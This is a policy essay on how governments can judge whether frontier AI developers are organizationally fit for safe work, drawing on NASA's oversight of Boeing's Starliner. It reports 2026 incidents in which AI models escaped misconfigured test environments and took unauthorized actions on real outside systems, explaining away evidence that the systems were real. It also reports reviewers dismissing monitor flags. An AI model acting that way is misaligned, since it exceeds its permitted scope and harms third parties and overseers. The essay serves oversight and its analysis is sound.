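# How governments can assess whether a frontier AI developer's organization is capable of safe work

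## What it means to judge a developer's organization

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments buy these companies' products, write laws about them, and test their models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. An organizational assessment examines the company instead of the model, to find out whether the people who build and release these systems can do dangerous work safely and would notice if they were failing. The practice predates frontier AI. Nuclear regulators examine the companies that run reactors as well as the reactors themselves, and bank supervisors examine how banks are run as well as their balance sheets. NASA has also reviewed the organizations of SpaceX and Boeing, which it hired to carry astronauts.

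### What outsiders can inspect

Outsiders usually begin with the model, which they can question, attack and score. The developer publishes a system card with each major model, a document that reports the developer's own test results and the faults it knows about. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, compared the twelve frameworks then in existence in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). All twelve included measures against misuse of a released model and addressed accountability. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development.

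A developer's safety framework states the conditions under which the company intends to halt a release, but it doesn't show who can really stop one or whether that person has ever done so. A system card doesn't show whether an engineer who finds a broken safeguard can get the finding to the decision-maker in time, or how much of it gets left out as it passes through management. Neither document shows whether staff follow the written procedure when doing so has serious drawbacks.

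More rigorous testing of the model does not fill these gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and treating the result as a verdict on the whole. The paper argues that risk arises from the interaction between software, computing hardware and governance practices, and that a model can do harm before the company releases it.

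### Four terms and one release decision

Four terms in this field sound alike and measure different things. An invented case helps to pull them apart.

Larkfield, an imaginary developer, plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday a tester finds that the filter that should block help with cyberattacks fails when the user writes in Portuguese. Larkfield's written procedure requires the tester to log the failure and grade it. Any failure graded "serious" goes to a release committee, which must sign off before launch. The log, the grades and the committee are part of Larkfield's **safety management system**, the written procedures a company uses to find, decide on and track its risks.

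In Larkfield's March staff survey, 87% agreed that they could raise a safety concern without hurting their careers. That figure measures **safety climate**, which is what staff say about safety at one moment. It is informative, but the tester completed the survey in a month with no launch and might have answered differently during one.

On Tuesday evening the tester's manager reads the log entry. A competitor released a model last week. The manager asks whether "serious" is a bit strong for a problem in one language, but doesn't tell the tester to drop the matter. The tester has seen three colleagues' findings downgraded to "moderate" in launch week, and lowers the grade. Nobody has broken a rule, but the committee never hears about the problem. This outcome was the result of **safety culture**, the shared values and habits that determine how people act when safety conflicts with schedule,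 cost or rank.

If the tester holds firm and the committee meets, the outcome still depends on whether anyone in the room can tell a real failure from a flaw in the test, whether Larkfield has engineers free to repair the filter, and whether the chair can move the date. These are questions of **organizational capability**, the broadest of the four terms, which covers whether a company has the people, authority, procedures and habits to do dangerous work safely and to notice when it is failing. Everyone at a company can be candid and well-meaning, and the company can still lack this capability if, for example, it has too few engineers.

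So an assessor cannot measure all of these by measuring one of them. Larkfield would do well on both a document review and a survey, and it would still ship the broken filter.

### Schein's three levels

Much of the thinking about organizational culture goes back to Edgar Schein, an MIT psychologist whose *Organizational Culture and Leadership* first appeared in 1985. Schein divided culture into three levels by how easily an observer can see them.

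The surface level consists of artifacts, the things a visitor can see or hear. At an AI developer, these include the release checklist, the channel where staff post incidents, and who sits in the launch meeting. Artifacts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A very long checklist may mean that staff take great care, or that they are afraid to remove anything from it.

Stated values, which Schein called "espoused" values, are the level below artifacts. They are what members of the organization say they believe, aloud and in documents, such as "We will delay a release if the safeguards are not ready."

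The bottom level consists of underlying assumptions, beliefs so settled that people have stopped treating them as beliefs. In Schein's account, they form when a group tries a way of working and it succeeds for so long that members no longer see it as a choice, and newcomers learn it as the way things are.

This third level has the most influence on how people act under pressure, and it is the hardest to observe, because people cannot report a belief they don't notice they hold. A survey can ask about an assumption only if its writer already suspected it. Documents will mostly omit it too, since few people write down what seems obvious. An assessor has to infer it, often from conflicts between the artifacts and the stated values. Suppose the policy gives the head of safety the power to stop a launch, but the calendar shows that their first meeting about each launch comes after the company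 has announced the date. The assessor can infer that somebody at the company assumes launches will go ahead.

Such inferences can be wrong. Two competent assessors may interpret the same mismatch differently, and a company of several thousand people is unlikely to share a single set of assumptions. Schein later wrote about the separate cultures of operators, engineers and executives inside one firm. At an AI developer, the security staff and the people who train the models may take different things for granted.

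### The 2026 test-environment incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations. A fourth, from January, turned up in August. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises that the same outside partner, Irregular, had built. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet.

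Tests run after the incidents revealed a good deal about the models involved. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes how the company simulated parts of the situation and tested several models in it. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried the company most, was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The company identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Someone with access to the models and no knowledge of the company could in principle have established all of this. But the company's audits before release gave no warning, because nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution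 within its permitted scope.

An assessor has to look at the organization to learn why the connection was open and why nobody noticed between January and July. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner. It said that checks such as validating every internet path before the runs began and watching the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment itself. It also reported that a big security drive, under way since early April, had moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy but had left out evaluations, especially third-party ones.

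One sentence in the July post suggests why a company that put so much effort into security left out the exercises in which its models practice breaking into things. The company wrote that a test range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", since nothing inside it is real, and that it now had to change how it modeled such threats. The belief that such a range is low-risk looks very much like one of Schein's underlying assumptions, sensible enough that nobody had reason to argue about it until it failed. This reading is an inference from the company's own posts, and an assessor would want to ask the engineers who planned the security drive whether anyone proposed including third-party tests and, if so, what they heard back.

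The August post also reports that by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments (the simulated tasks on which its models practice) faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such lapses contributed to the incidents. A test of the finished model may catch the resulting behavior, but someone has to examine the review queue and talk to the reviewers to learn why they dismissed flags and whether workload or a release date was a factor.

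People have disagreed about which kind of cause mattered more. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as their developers intend. The outside security specialists quoted in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) also drew a lesson about operational controls. By September Anthropic had changed its mind about the models and conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It still held that the incidents would not have happened in a properly sealed environment. Both causes seem to have been necessary, so a government that examined only the models or only the company would have missed one of them.

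In its August post, Anthropic wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor", because the incidents took place in a third party's environment. In the same post, it described them as a failure of operational security. The two statements are compatible if a contractor's test range lies outside the company's internal security. An assessor should judge whether it belongs outside, rather than leave that to the company alone.

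### Buyer, regulator, voluntary evaluator

What a government can do about any of this depends on the role in which it arrives.

A government that buys AI wants to know whether it can rely on the company for a particular job. It can require access to the company's records and staff in the contract. It can also switch to another supplier, but this gives it strong leverage only if a suitable alternative exists and the contract is large enough to matter to the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits of developers part of public procurement, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defense.

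A regulator assesses whether a company meets a legal standard, and the company cannot opt out. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced by METR, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, "implement" and "comply with" a safety framework. The last two requirements make staff conduct a legal matter, and testing a model cannot establish whether staff complied.

A voluntary evaluator has access only with the developer's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, works largely this way. Such an evaluator can still find and report problems. On August 4, 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. The weakness of voluntary evaluation is that the developer can withdraw access, whereas it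 cannot opt out of oversight that the law requires. Gyges (2026) makes this argument about METR's work inside Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and it applies equally to a government institute without legal powers. But a willing developer can also grant access quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team about a month after the company had promised stronger outside assessment.

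A single government may hold all three roles at once, in different agencies that do not necessarily talk to each other.

### The company holds the evidence

Whatever the assessor's role, the company knows it is being assessed and controls most of the evidence. Its staff wrote the documents, its managers can suggest whom to interview, and its engineers run the systems that hold the logs. The danger is that the assessment will find a dysfunctional organization sound. This can happen even if nobody conspires to mislead the assessor, because people make things look better when they expect an inspection.

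METR's reviews of Anthropic show fairly well how judging a developer's organization works when the company cooperates. When METR reviewed the company's report on sabotage risk in October 2025, Anthropic supplied all the nonpublic evidence, which consisted of internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. A year later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

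The next engagement went deeper, but this time the limit was on what could be published. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data and could publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. The access was still useful. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold, a disagreement that outsiders can read about but cannot fully assess.

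Anthropic reasonably points out that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. A government assessor with the right clearances could see material that the public never will, but might not get to choose which material. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use nonpublic information, and they propose grading audits partly by how far the auditor has to take the company's word. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic worry that companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, so the science does not yet support the talk of auditing.

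Readers of the company's own disclosures are in an even weaker position, because they cannot tell from the published pages whether the company left out the worst findings. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found parts of the August report alarming but was moderately reassured that the company had published so much, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

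Even an honest company may not know what its own records contain. Anthropic's first search for incidents, run quickly with AI agents, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and this led Anthropic to the fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

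## How NASA judged Boeing and SpaceX

NASA's Commercial Crew Program is the closest precedent for a government that buys a dangerous service from private developers and has to decide whether they are fit to supply it. After NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it had no American vehicle that could take astronauts to the International Space Station. It bought seats on Russia's Soyuz capsule for as much as $90 million each, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* (2026), an overview by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the agency. Through the Commercial Crew Program, NASA would buy the rides from American companies.

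Over the following years NASA ordered one review of SpaceX's workplace culture and two of Boeing's. In 2024 it launched two astronauts in a Boeing capsule that lost part of its steering on the way to the station. An investigation found as much wrong with NASA as with Boeing.

### What NASA bought in 2014

In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing a $4.2 billion fixed-price contract for a capsule called Starliner, and SpaceX a $2.6 billion one for Crew Dragon. Under a fixed-price contract the company pays for overruns, whereas under the older cost-plus contracts the government covers the company's costs and adds a fee. By 2025 Starliner's extra costs had passed $2 billion and Boeing had absorbed most of them, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

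Boeing and SpaceX own their vehicles and NASA buys flights on them, but NASA must first certify that each vehicle is safe enough for its astronauts. Each company had to fly a test without a crew and then a test with one. NASA let each company decide much of how to prove its vehicle was safe. As SpacePolicyOnline's *Loverro* (2020) explains, NASA asked Boeing how it planned to demonstrate that Starliner was safe. Boeing proposed an uncrewed flight that would dock with the station, NASA agreed, and the proposal became part of the contract. Under California's frontier AI law, the developer similarly writes its own safety framework and the state then holds the developer to it.

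NASA distinguishes between insight (seeing a contractor's work) and oversight (having the power to direct or reject it). The commercial model gave the agency less of both. The 2026 investigation, quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* (2026), found that the program's governing agreements had "prohibited" NASA teams from giving feedback during key design phases. When the teams did give feedback, they could not insist that anyone resolve it.

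NASA gave Boeing the highest suitability score and the highest confidence rating of any bidder, according to Andersen's *Houston, We Have a Problem*. Boeing had worked with NASA since the beginning of human spaceflight, while SpaceX was a relative newcomer. Both companies agreed to have vehicles ready by 2017 and missed that date.

### The culture reviews of 2018

In September 2018 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, smoked marijuana and drank whiskey on a popular podcast. Later that year NASA announced that it would review the safety culture of both SpaceX and Boeing. Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, told reporters that Musk's behavior had helped trigger his concern but that he would have ordered the reviews anyway. SpacePolicyOnline's *Bridenstine* (2018) reports that he had read the investigations of the Apollo 1 fire and the Challenger and Columbia disasters while preparing for his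 confirmation hearings. All of them found that some workers had been reluctant to raise concerns that might have averted the accident. Bridenstine wanted to assess the companies' cultures before anybody flew.

NASA described the review as a series of individual interviews with a cross-section of employees, from senior managers to engineers and technicians. Bridenstine wanted to be sure that staff did not feel pressed by cost or schedule and could raise "red flags" freely. But the review also covered compliance with rules on illegal drugs, which seems to have made its purpose less clear. SpaceX responded that its drug-free workplace programs exceeded its contractual obligations. Boeing responded that its culture "ensures the integrity, safety and quality of our products". Both companies made these statements, which were espoused values in Schein's terms, before the review's results were known.

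The 2014 contracts did not cover such a review. NASA paid SpaceX $5 million for it and Boeing nothing, according to a Politico investigation described in *After Musk's Pot Escapade, NASA Paid for SpaceX's Safety Review* (Howell, 2019). NASA said it was standard practice to pay for work beyond the original contract, but did not explain why it paid only one company.

It is unclear what happened to Boeing's review. According to Fox Business' *NASA pays for $5M safety review at SpaceX*, it "was later halted". But a NASA spokesman told Politico in October 2019 that, after discussions with Boeing, the agency had decided not to change the contract "to carry out the assessment that's underway". Boeing may have been going ahead at its own expense, or the spokesman may have been describing something smaller than the review NASA had announced. Neither article reports any findings about either company.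 The public knows what the SpaceX review cost and roughly how it worked, but can't tell from these accounts whether it changed anything.

### The failed test flight of 2019

Boeing launched Starliner without a crew on December 20, 2019. The capsule was supposed to set its clock from the rocket, but a coding error made it take the time too early, leaving the clock about eleven hours off. After separating from the rocket, Starliner failed to fire its engines correctly to enter orbit. By the time engineers intervened, it had used too much fuel to reach the station.

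Engineers then searched the rest of the software while the capsule was in orbit. On the night before landing, they found another error in the code that steers the discarded service module away from the crew module. The two modules could have collided, which might have damaged the heat shield. Boeing uploaded a correction less than three hours before the landing. "We found it because we went looking," said Jim Chilton, a senior vice president at Boeing, as quoted by GeekWire in February 2020.

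Boeing had missed the clock error because it tested the flight in segments. Its simulation stopped at launch, and the error would have appeared only minutes later, when the capsule separated. Boeing set up an independent review team and asked NASA to join. The team listed 61 corrective actions for the two software errors, and Boeing accepted all of them. The team also identified organizational problems. In response, Boeing promised to change the authority of its engineering boards and how it reviews and approves problem reports.

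Douglas Loverro, who led human spaceflight at NASA, called the two errors "likely only symptoms" of a process that had let mistakes slip through design, development and testing. He compared finding such mistakes to checking a spare tire, since you do not discover that the spare is flat by driving the car. He was also influenced by news from elsewhere in Boeing that software and training failures had led to two fatal crashes of the company's 737 MAX airliner.

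NASA therefore ordered an Organizational Safety Assessment of Boeing, to take place before any crewed flight. NASA's March 2020 update describes an assessment much like the one planned in 2018, with individual interviews of a sample of senior managers, middle managers and supervisors, and engineers and technicians at various sites. It is hard to establish whether NASA completed it. Neither the agency's February 2026 announcement on the crewed flight nor the inspector general's June 2026 summary of the program mentions the assessment. The administrator's 2026 letter to staff also omits it, though the letter goes through Starliner's history flight by flight.

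Because NASA has not published a result, outsiders cannot tell whether it never finished its assessment of Boeing, wrongly found the company sound, or found problems that nobody fixed. These possibilities have very different implications for anyone who wants to copy the method.

### Watching the newcomer

NASA also examined its own part in the 2019 failure. In July 2020 Commercial Crew Program manager Steve Stich acknowledged that the agency had overseen SpaceX's software process more closely than Boeing's because SpaceX's was new to NASA. BNN Bloomberg reported that Boeing used the same traditional approach as NASA, in which software engineers built and tested their code and then delivered it to other teams. SpaceX expected developers to make sure their code still worked once it was part of a larger system. Boeing's process had let the errors through, and NASA said it would learn from SpaceX's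 approach.

It is reasonable to watch a novel method closely, but NASA was wrong to treat its familiarity with Boeing's kind of process as evidence that the process was working. NASA knew how it was supposed to work and had not checked enough how it was working at Boeing that year. A government could easily make the same mistake with AI developers by focusing on the young company with odd methods and relaxing about the one whose safety researchers it has known for years.

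NASA's repairs in 2020 had a different kind of gap, which concerned the spacecraft's thrusters. The agency placed staff with Boeing's software team, planned extra audits of the flight code, and reopened its hazard reports. The joint review was set up to explain three anomalies, the two software errors and a communications fault. But ten thrusters had also shut down during the 2019 flight, after the clock error caused them to fire excessively. It was easy to attribute the shutdowns to the software, but the thrusters themselves failed in 2024.

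### The crewed flight

Starliner's second uncrewed test also had problems. In August 2021, 13 of 24 valves in the propulsion system stuck during the countdown, and Boeing had to replace the service module. When the capsule flew in May 2022, it reached the station, but three thrusters failed on the way. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that investigators of such problems often stopped at the immediate cause, applied a fix, or accepted an "unexplained anomaly". Sometimes they got the immediate cause wrong too.

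Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might face temperatures beyond their qualification limits, the range in which Boeing had demonstrated that they work. NASA still accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight. According to the investigators' report, covered in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), NASA did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and mischaracterized how severe they were.

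Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched aboard Boeing's Starliner on June 5, 2024. As they approached the space station, five thrusters failed, and the capsule could no longer move forward or fully control its pitch and yaw. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the five and docked. Engineers spent the summer trying to work out whether Starliner could bring the astronauts home. In September, NASA sent it back empty, 93 days into a mission planned for eight to fourteen. During the return, a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving one working thruster for that axis of control. If that one had also failed with people aboard, they would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

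NASA at first let the Commercial Crew Program investigate itself. It also did not declare a mishap, although the costs were a hundred times the threshold for Type A, its most serious category. Isaacman wrote that concern for the program's reputation influenced that decision, which NASA took 21 months to correct. Type A is a broad category that includes the loss of Challenger and Columbia but also any accident that costs more than $2 million. The Space Review mentions a recent Type A mishap in which a research plane landed with its wheels up and nobody was hurt.

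In February 2025 NASA chartered an independent team, which finished its report that November. NASA published the report on February 19, 2026. Isaacman had flown twice on SpaceX's Crew Dragon as a private astronaut and had held no post at NASA during the mission, so he risked little by harshly criticizing Boeing and his predecessors. But the investigators had finished their work before he took office.

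### What 66 interviews turned up

The team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, for the organizational part of the report. It named three root causes, none of them a technical fault. First, NASA's hands-off approach early in the program had left the agency without enough data or knowledge to accept a vehicle still in development as if it were a finished service. Second, Boeing's systems engineering, the work of making the parts function together, was inadequate during design, and the thrusters ended up operating outside their qualified range. Third, NASA's Commercial Crew Program wanted two successful providers and took on more risk to get them. Two of the three causes therefore lie with NASA, the customer. Aerospace America noted that the physical cause of the thruster failures was still unknown when the report came out.

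The investigators also found that the program spent 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch, as the dates kept slipping a little at a time. Isaacman counted more than thirty scheduled launch attempts and wrote of cumulative pressure and "decision fatigue". When a launch is always a few months away, there is never a good time to start a long test, even if the delays add up to more than enough time for one.

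This figure would not work unchanged for AI developers. A developer that releases a model every few months is always within six months of a launch, so it would score 60 out of 60 whether it was careful or reckless. An assessor would need a different measure, such as how often the company postponed a release because a safety test was unfinished, and how often it shortened the test.

While Starliner was docked, some staff felt that NASA had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Nobody fully understood the thrusters that summer, so neither side could prove its case, and the outcome depended largely on who had the burden of proof. If the doubters had it, the crew would fly even though the thrusters weren't understood. An AI developer faces the same question when it can't tell whether a model has a dangerous ability. An assessor could ask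 the people in a release meeting what would have happened if the evidence had been inconclusive.

*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026), by a management scholar who had studied the Columbia disaster, quotes a long passage from the report about the discussions of the crew's return. According to the report, leaders at the program and at Boeing kept conveying that they were ready to undock, which many people found premature. Staff believed that the program's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and some stopped speaking up. "People said, 'Why bother?'" one interviewee recalled. Others heard the presentations of data as lobbying, and there was yelling. The mission team published no agenda for its meetings, so people attended every one in case it was the one that decided how the crew would come home.

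The interviewees suspected that their managers were still relying on an assumption from the Shuttle program, where several of the senior managers had worked. This is the kind of underlying assumption that Schein studied. Managers made some Shuttle decisions when a crew in trouble had no safe place to wait and no other ride home, so they had to accept the risk of returning in the damaged vehicle. In 2024 the crew could live on a space station, and another company's capsule could fetch them. The interviewees may have been wrong about what their managers were thinking, but a questionnaire would have been unlikely to produce this explanation.

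The investigators also made some positive findings. Crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout, and they praised the decision to go ahead with the docking. Officials outside the program, including the technical authorities whom NASA appoints to give an independent engineering view, felt ignored, but people above the program intervened to secure the additional analysis before the final decision. Discussions improved after Boeing changed some key personnel, and NASA ultimately chose the cautious option. The bad climate in the meetings did not by itself produce a bad decision, apparently because people outside the program had enough formal authority to force further analysis.

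The report is 311 pages long (Michigan Public, 2026), and NASA redacted it in coordination with Boeing. Many passages are blacked out in the technical sections, but fewer are in the section on the organization. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants governments to publish assessments of AI developers. Describing how a company's staff argue about risk may embarrass the company, but it reveals less to competitors than the design of a thruster or the details of a training method.

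### Boeing's reply

Boeing did not take part in NASA's press conference. It issued a statement thanking the agency for a thorough investigation and disputed none of the findings. The company said that in the 18 months since the flight it had made "substantial progress on corrective actions" and had "driven significant cultural changes across the team that directly align with the findings". Payload reported that Boeing had also carried out its own detailed investigation.

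In its statement, Boeing neither names the cultural changes nor measures them. It may well have made them. It had replaced people during the mission, and NASA's investigators thought this had helped. But in 2018 the company had said just as confidently that its culture ensured safety, so its own account is weak evidence. An assessor would want to know what an engineer with an awkward test result would do now that they would not have done in 2023, and would then look for a case where an engineer did it.

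### Overconfidence and unused rights

In June 2026 NASA's inspector general published an audit of the whole program, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. According to the audit, NASA was initially overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience in space and was using components that had already flown. *NASA IG cites overconfidence and unrealistic schedules for Starliner woes* (2026) reports that this overconfidence led NASA to accept unrealistic timelines, which then created schedule pressure.

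A component that worked in an earlier spacecraft may face different heat, loads or firing patterns in a new one. A similar problem arises if an AI developer argues that a new model is safe because it uses the same safeguards as the last one. The safeguards' record is some evidence of safety, but it covers only the models and uses in which the company tried them.

The auditors also found that NASA had a limited contractual right to Boeing's flight-simulator training data but did not exercise that right before the crewed flight, so it did not fully analyze the failures that had occurred in simulation. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that the data would probably have helped with crew safety. The published summary does not explain why NASA didn't request it. The auditors warned that staff shortages may hinder future oversight, but the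 earlier lapse could as easily have come from the confidence they describe, since people seldom request data they expect to be fine.

NASA accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. It agreed, for example, to withhold payments to Boeing until it certifies Starliner and to obtain access to the companies' simulation tests of hardware and software changes. The inspector general questioned $127.9 million that NASA had paid Boeing for flights NASA had authorized too early. The inspector general had made a similar complaint in 2019 about extra money for Boeing, but its two 2026 summaries give different sums for that money, $43 million and $187 million.

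### How much two companies can prove

SpaceX won certification in 2020 and had completed twelve crewed missions by June 2026. Zimmerman, who writes about the space industry, argues from this record that NASA's light oversight cannot have been the problem. SpaceX had the same freedom as Boeing and built a capsule that works, so he thinks NASA should stop buying from the company that failed. He fears that closer control would drive the better companies away.

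The objection to the investigators' first root cause is fair, but SpaceX did not have quite the same freedom as Boeing. According to Stich, NASA watched SpaceX's software more closely than Boeing's. SpaceX had also been flying a cargo version of its capsule to the station since 2012, which gave it years of practice without risking a crew. The culture review, the different approach to software and any differences in talent and management could also help explain why one company succeeded and the other failed. Nobody can separate the effects of these factors by comparing only two companies.

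SpaceX's later record does not show that the culture review NASA ordered in 2018 worked. A reader commenting on Zimmerman's post noted that a Crew Dragon capsule exploded on a test stand in April 2019. The explosion doesn't show that the review failed either, because test stands are meant to reveal faults while nobody is aboard. A run of successful flights is also weaker evidence about an organization than it looks, since the Shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster.

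Hindsight is another difficulty. The investigators held their interviews after the thrusters had failed and the capsule had come back empty. People who had argued for caution could feel vindicated, and may have remembered their warnings as clearer, and the opposition to them as ruder, than they were. Since Starliner did land safely, the other side could feel somewhat vindicated too. The investigators also knew which problems had turned out to be important, whereas in May 2024 the thrusters were one of many worries.

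Still, much of the evidence predates the launch. By then NASA knew about the early heat tests, the thruster failures on both uncrewed flights, and the unfinished corrective actions from the first of those flights, and it had admitted to watching Boeing less closely. Anyone could have counted the schedule delays. The comments under Zimmerman's post also quote a finding that the propulsion system lacked the required tolerance for two faults during the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. This flaw dated from early development but was noticed only shortly before the crewed launch. An assessor who had asked for the records in May 2024 could have built a worrying case from them without interviewing anyone. The interviews mainly help explain why the people who already had this information went ahead with the launch.

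Part of the explanation is that NASA needed Boeing and still does. SpaceX plans to retire Crew Dragon within a few years and replace it with a much larger ship that cannot dock with the station. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that in September 2026 NASA announced it would spend another $359 million on Starliner upgrades and new rocket certifications. NASA plans to fly cargo first and no astronauts until 2028. "We always were committed to seeing this through with Boeing," Isaacman said. Seven months earlier, he had published a report that identified the desire for two providers as a root cause of the failure.

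His position may be consistent. NASA took too much risk with Boeing because it wanted a second supplier, but having two also let it refuse to put Wilmore and Williams back in Starliner, since SpaceX could bring them home. A government that relies on several AI developers will face similar pressures. It will be tempted to judge the weakest of them sound in order to keep its options open, but if it has only one developer left, it may be unable to accept an unfavorable finding at all.

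## Getting the legal right to look inside a developer

NASA had a contractual right to Boeing's simulator data and didn't use it before the crewed flight. A government that wants to examine an AI developer usually has no such right. To discover Larkfield's downgraded log entry, an assessor would need the log with its edit history, a private conversation with the tester, and ideally a seat in the launch meeting where nobody brought the problem up. Each source of legal authority gives access to some of this evidence. As of early December 2026, no US law lets officials observe from inside a developer as it decides whether to release a model.

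### What a buyer can demand before signing

Before a US agency awards a contract, its contracting officer must find that the company is able and fit to perform it. The Congressional Research Service's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* distinguishes this finding about the company, called a responsibility determination, from the evaluation of its bid, which includes price and qualifications.

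Most of the seven standards in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.104-1 General standards* concern matters such as money, schedule and equipment, but one comes close to covering organizational capability. It requires a company to have the "necessary organization, experience, accounting and operational controls, and technical skills", including, where appropriate, quality assurance and safety programs for what it will supply. A contracting officer could reasonably take this to cover an AI developer's release committee and incident log. The standard's weakness is that a company without these things can still qualify by showing that it can obtain them.

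In federal contracting, the burden of proof is on the company. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 9* (2025), as rewritten in a government-wide overhaul, a contracting officer must find a company not responsible unless there is a clear indication that it is. Some NASA staff felt in 2024 that they had the opposite burden, of proving Starliner unsafe.

The officer must also consider past performance. If a company has recently been seriously deficient on a contract, the officer presumes it nonresponsible unless the causes were beyond its control or it has taken appropriate corrective action. Agencies share records of how contractors performed, but these cover government contracts, so an accident in a developer's own test range, with no federal customer, would not normally appear in them. The officer also cannot reject a newcomer solely because it has no relevant history.

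The overhaul also removed "special standards", which would have suited AI well. Under the older text, contracting officers developed these with the help of specialists when an acquisition called for them, published them in the solicitation and applied them to every bidder. An agency could have used them to require evidence of how a developer handles failed safety tests. The official contents list of the regulation's *9.104 Standards* still shows the section on special standards, but the section is empty in the overhaul text, which agencies can adopt before a formal rule change. The overhaul also empties the section on preaward surveys, in which government staff check a bidder's capability before award, sometimes on site. Agencies can still make the same demands through contract terms or the scoring of bids.

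So a contracting officer could refuse to buy from Larkfield unless it shared its log, but Larkfield could still withhold the log and give up the sale.

### Why commercial contracts give weak access

After the award, the agency has whatever rights the contract gives it. When the government orders supplies made to its own specification, the standard inspection clause lets it inspect and test them at any place and time, including during manufacture. But agencies buy most AI as a commercial product, on terms close to those of any large customer. The standard commercial clause lets them inspect and test what the seller tenders for acceptance. Under a long-standing rule, they otherwise rely on the seller's quality assurance, unless inspection during production is customary in that market. This is sensible for simple goods, but an assessor of a frontier model would want to examine the quality assurance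 itself.

Government auditors can usually see records that bear directly on the contract's transactions. That would cover invoices, but probably not the minutes of a committee deciding whether to release a model to millions of other customers. An agency that buys through a cloud provider may have no contract with the developer at all. Even with a contract, an agency can't put pressure on a developer by withholding payment if the price is trivial. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for a dollar.

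Federal guidance on buying AI has not filled the gap. The White House budget office's memorandum of April 2025 dealt mainly with competition, dependence on a single vendor, and control of government data. A second memorandum, from December 2025, was meant mainly to ensure that models were truthful and politically neutral. It told agencies that buy language models to obtain documents such as the acceptable-use policy and the model or system card, which developers already write for outsiders. Neither memorandum required interviews with staff or the records behind a release decision.

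An agency can negotiate for more, although it may need a waiver for terms that depart from commercial custom. Brundage and colleagues list what an auditor might need, in proportion to the audit's scope: model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. The last two matter most for assessing the organization. The access clause should let the assessor choose whom to interview and see earlier versions of edited records. It should also cover subcontractors, because all four of Anthropic's 2026 incidents took place in exercises that an outside partner had built. The agency should check for these terms before it signs the contract.

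### The Pentagon and Anthropic

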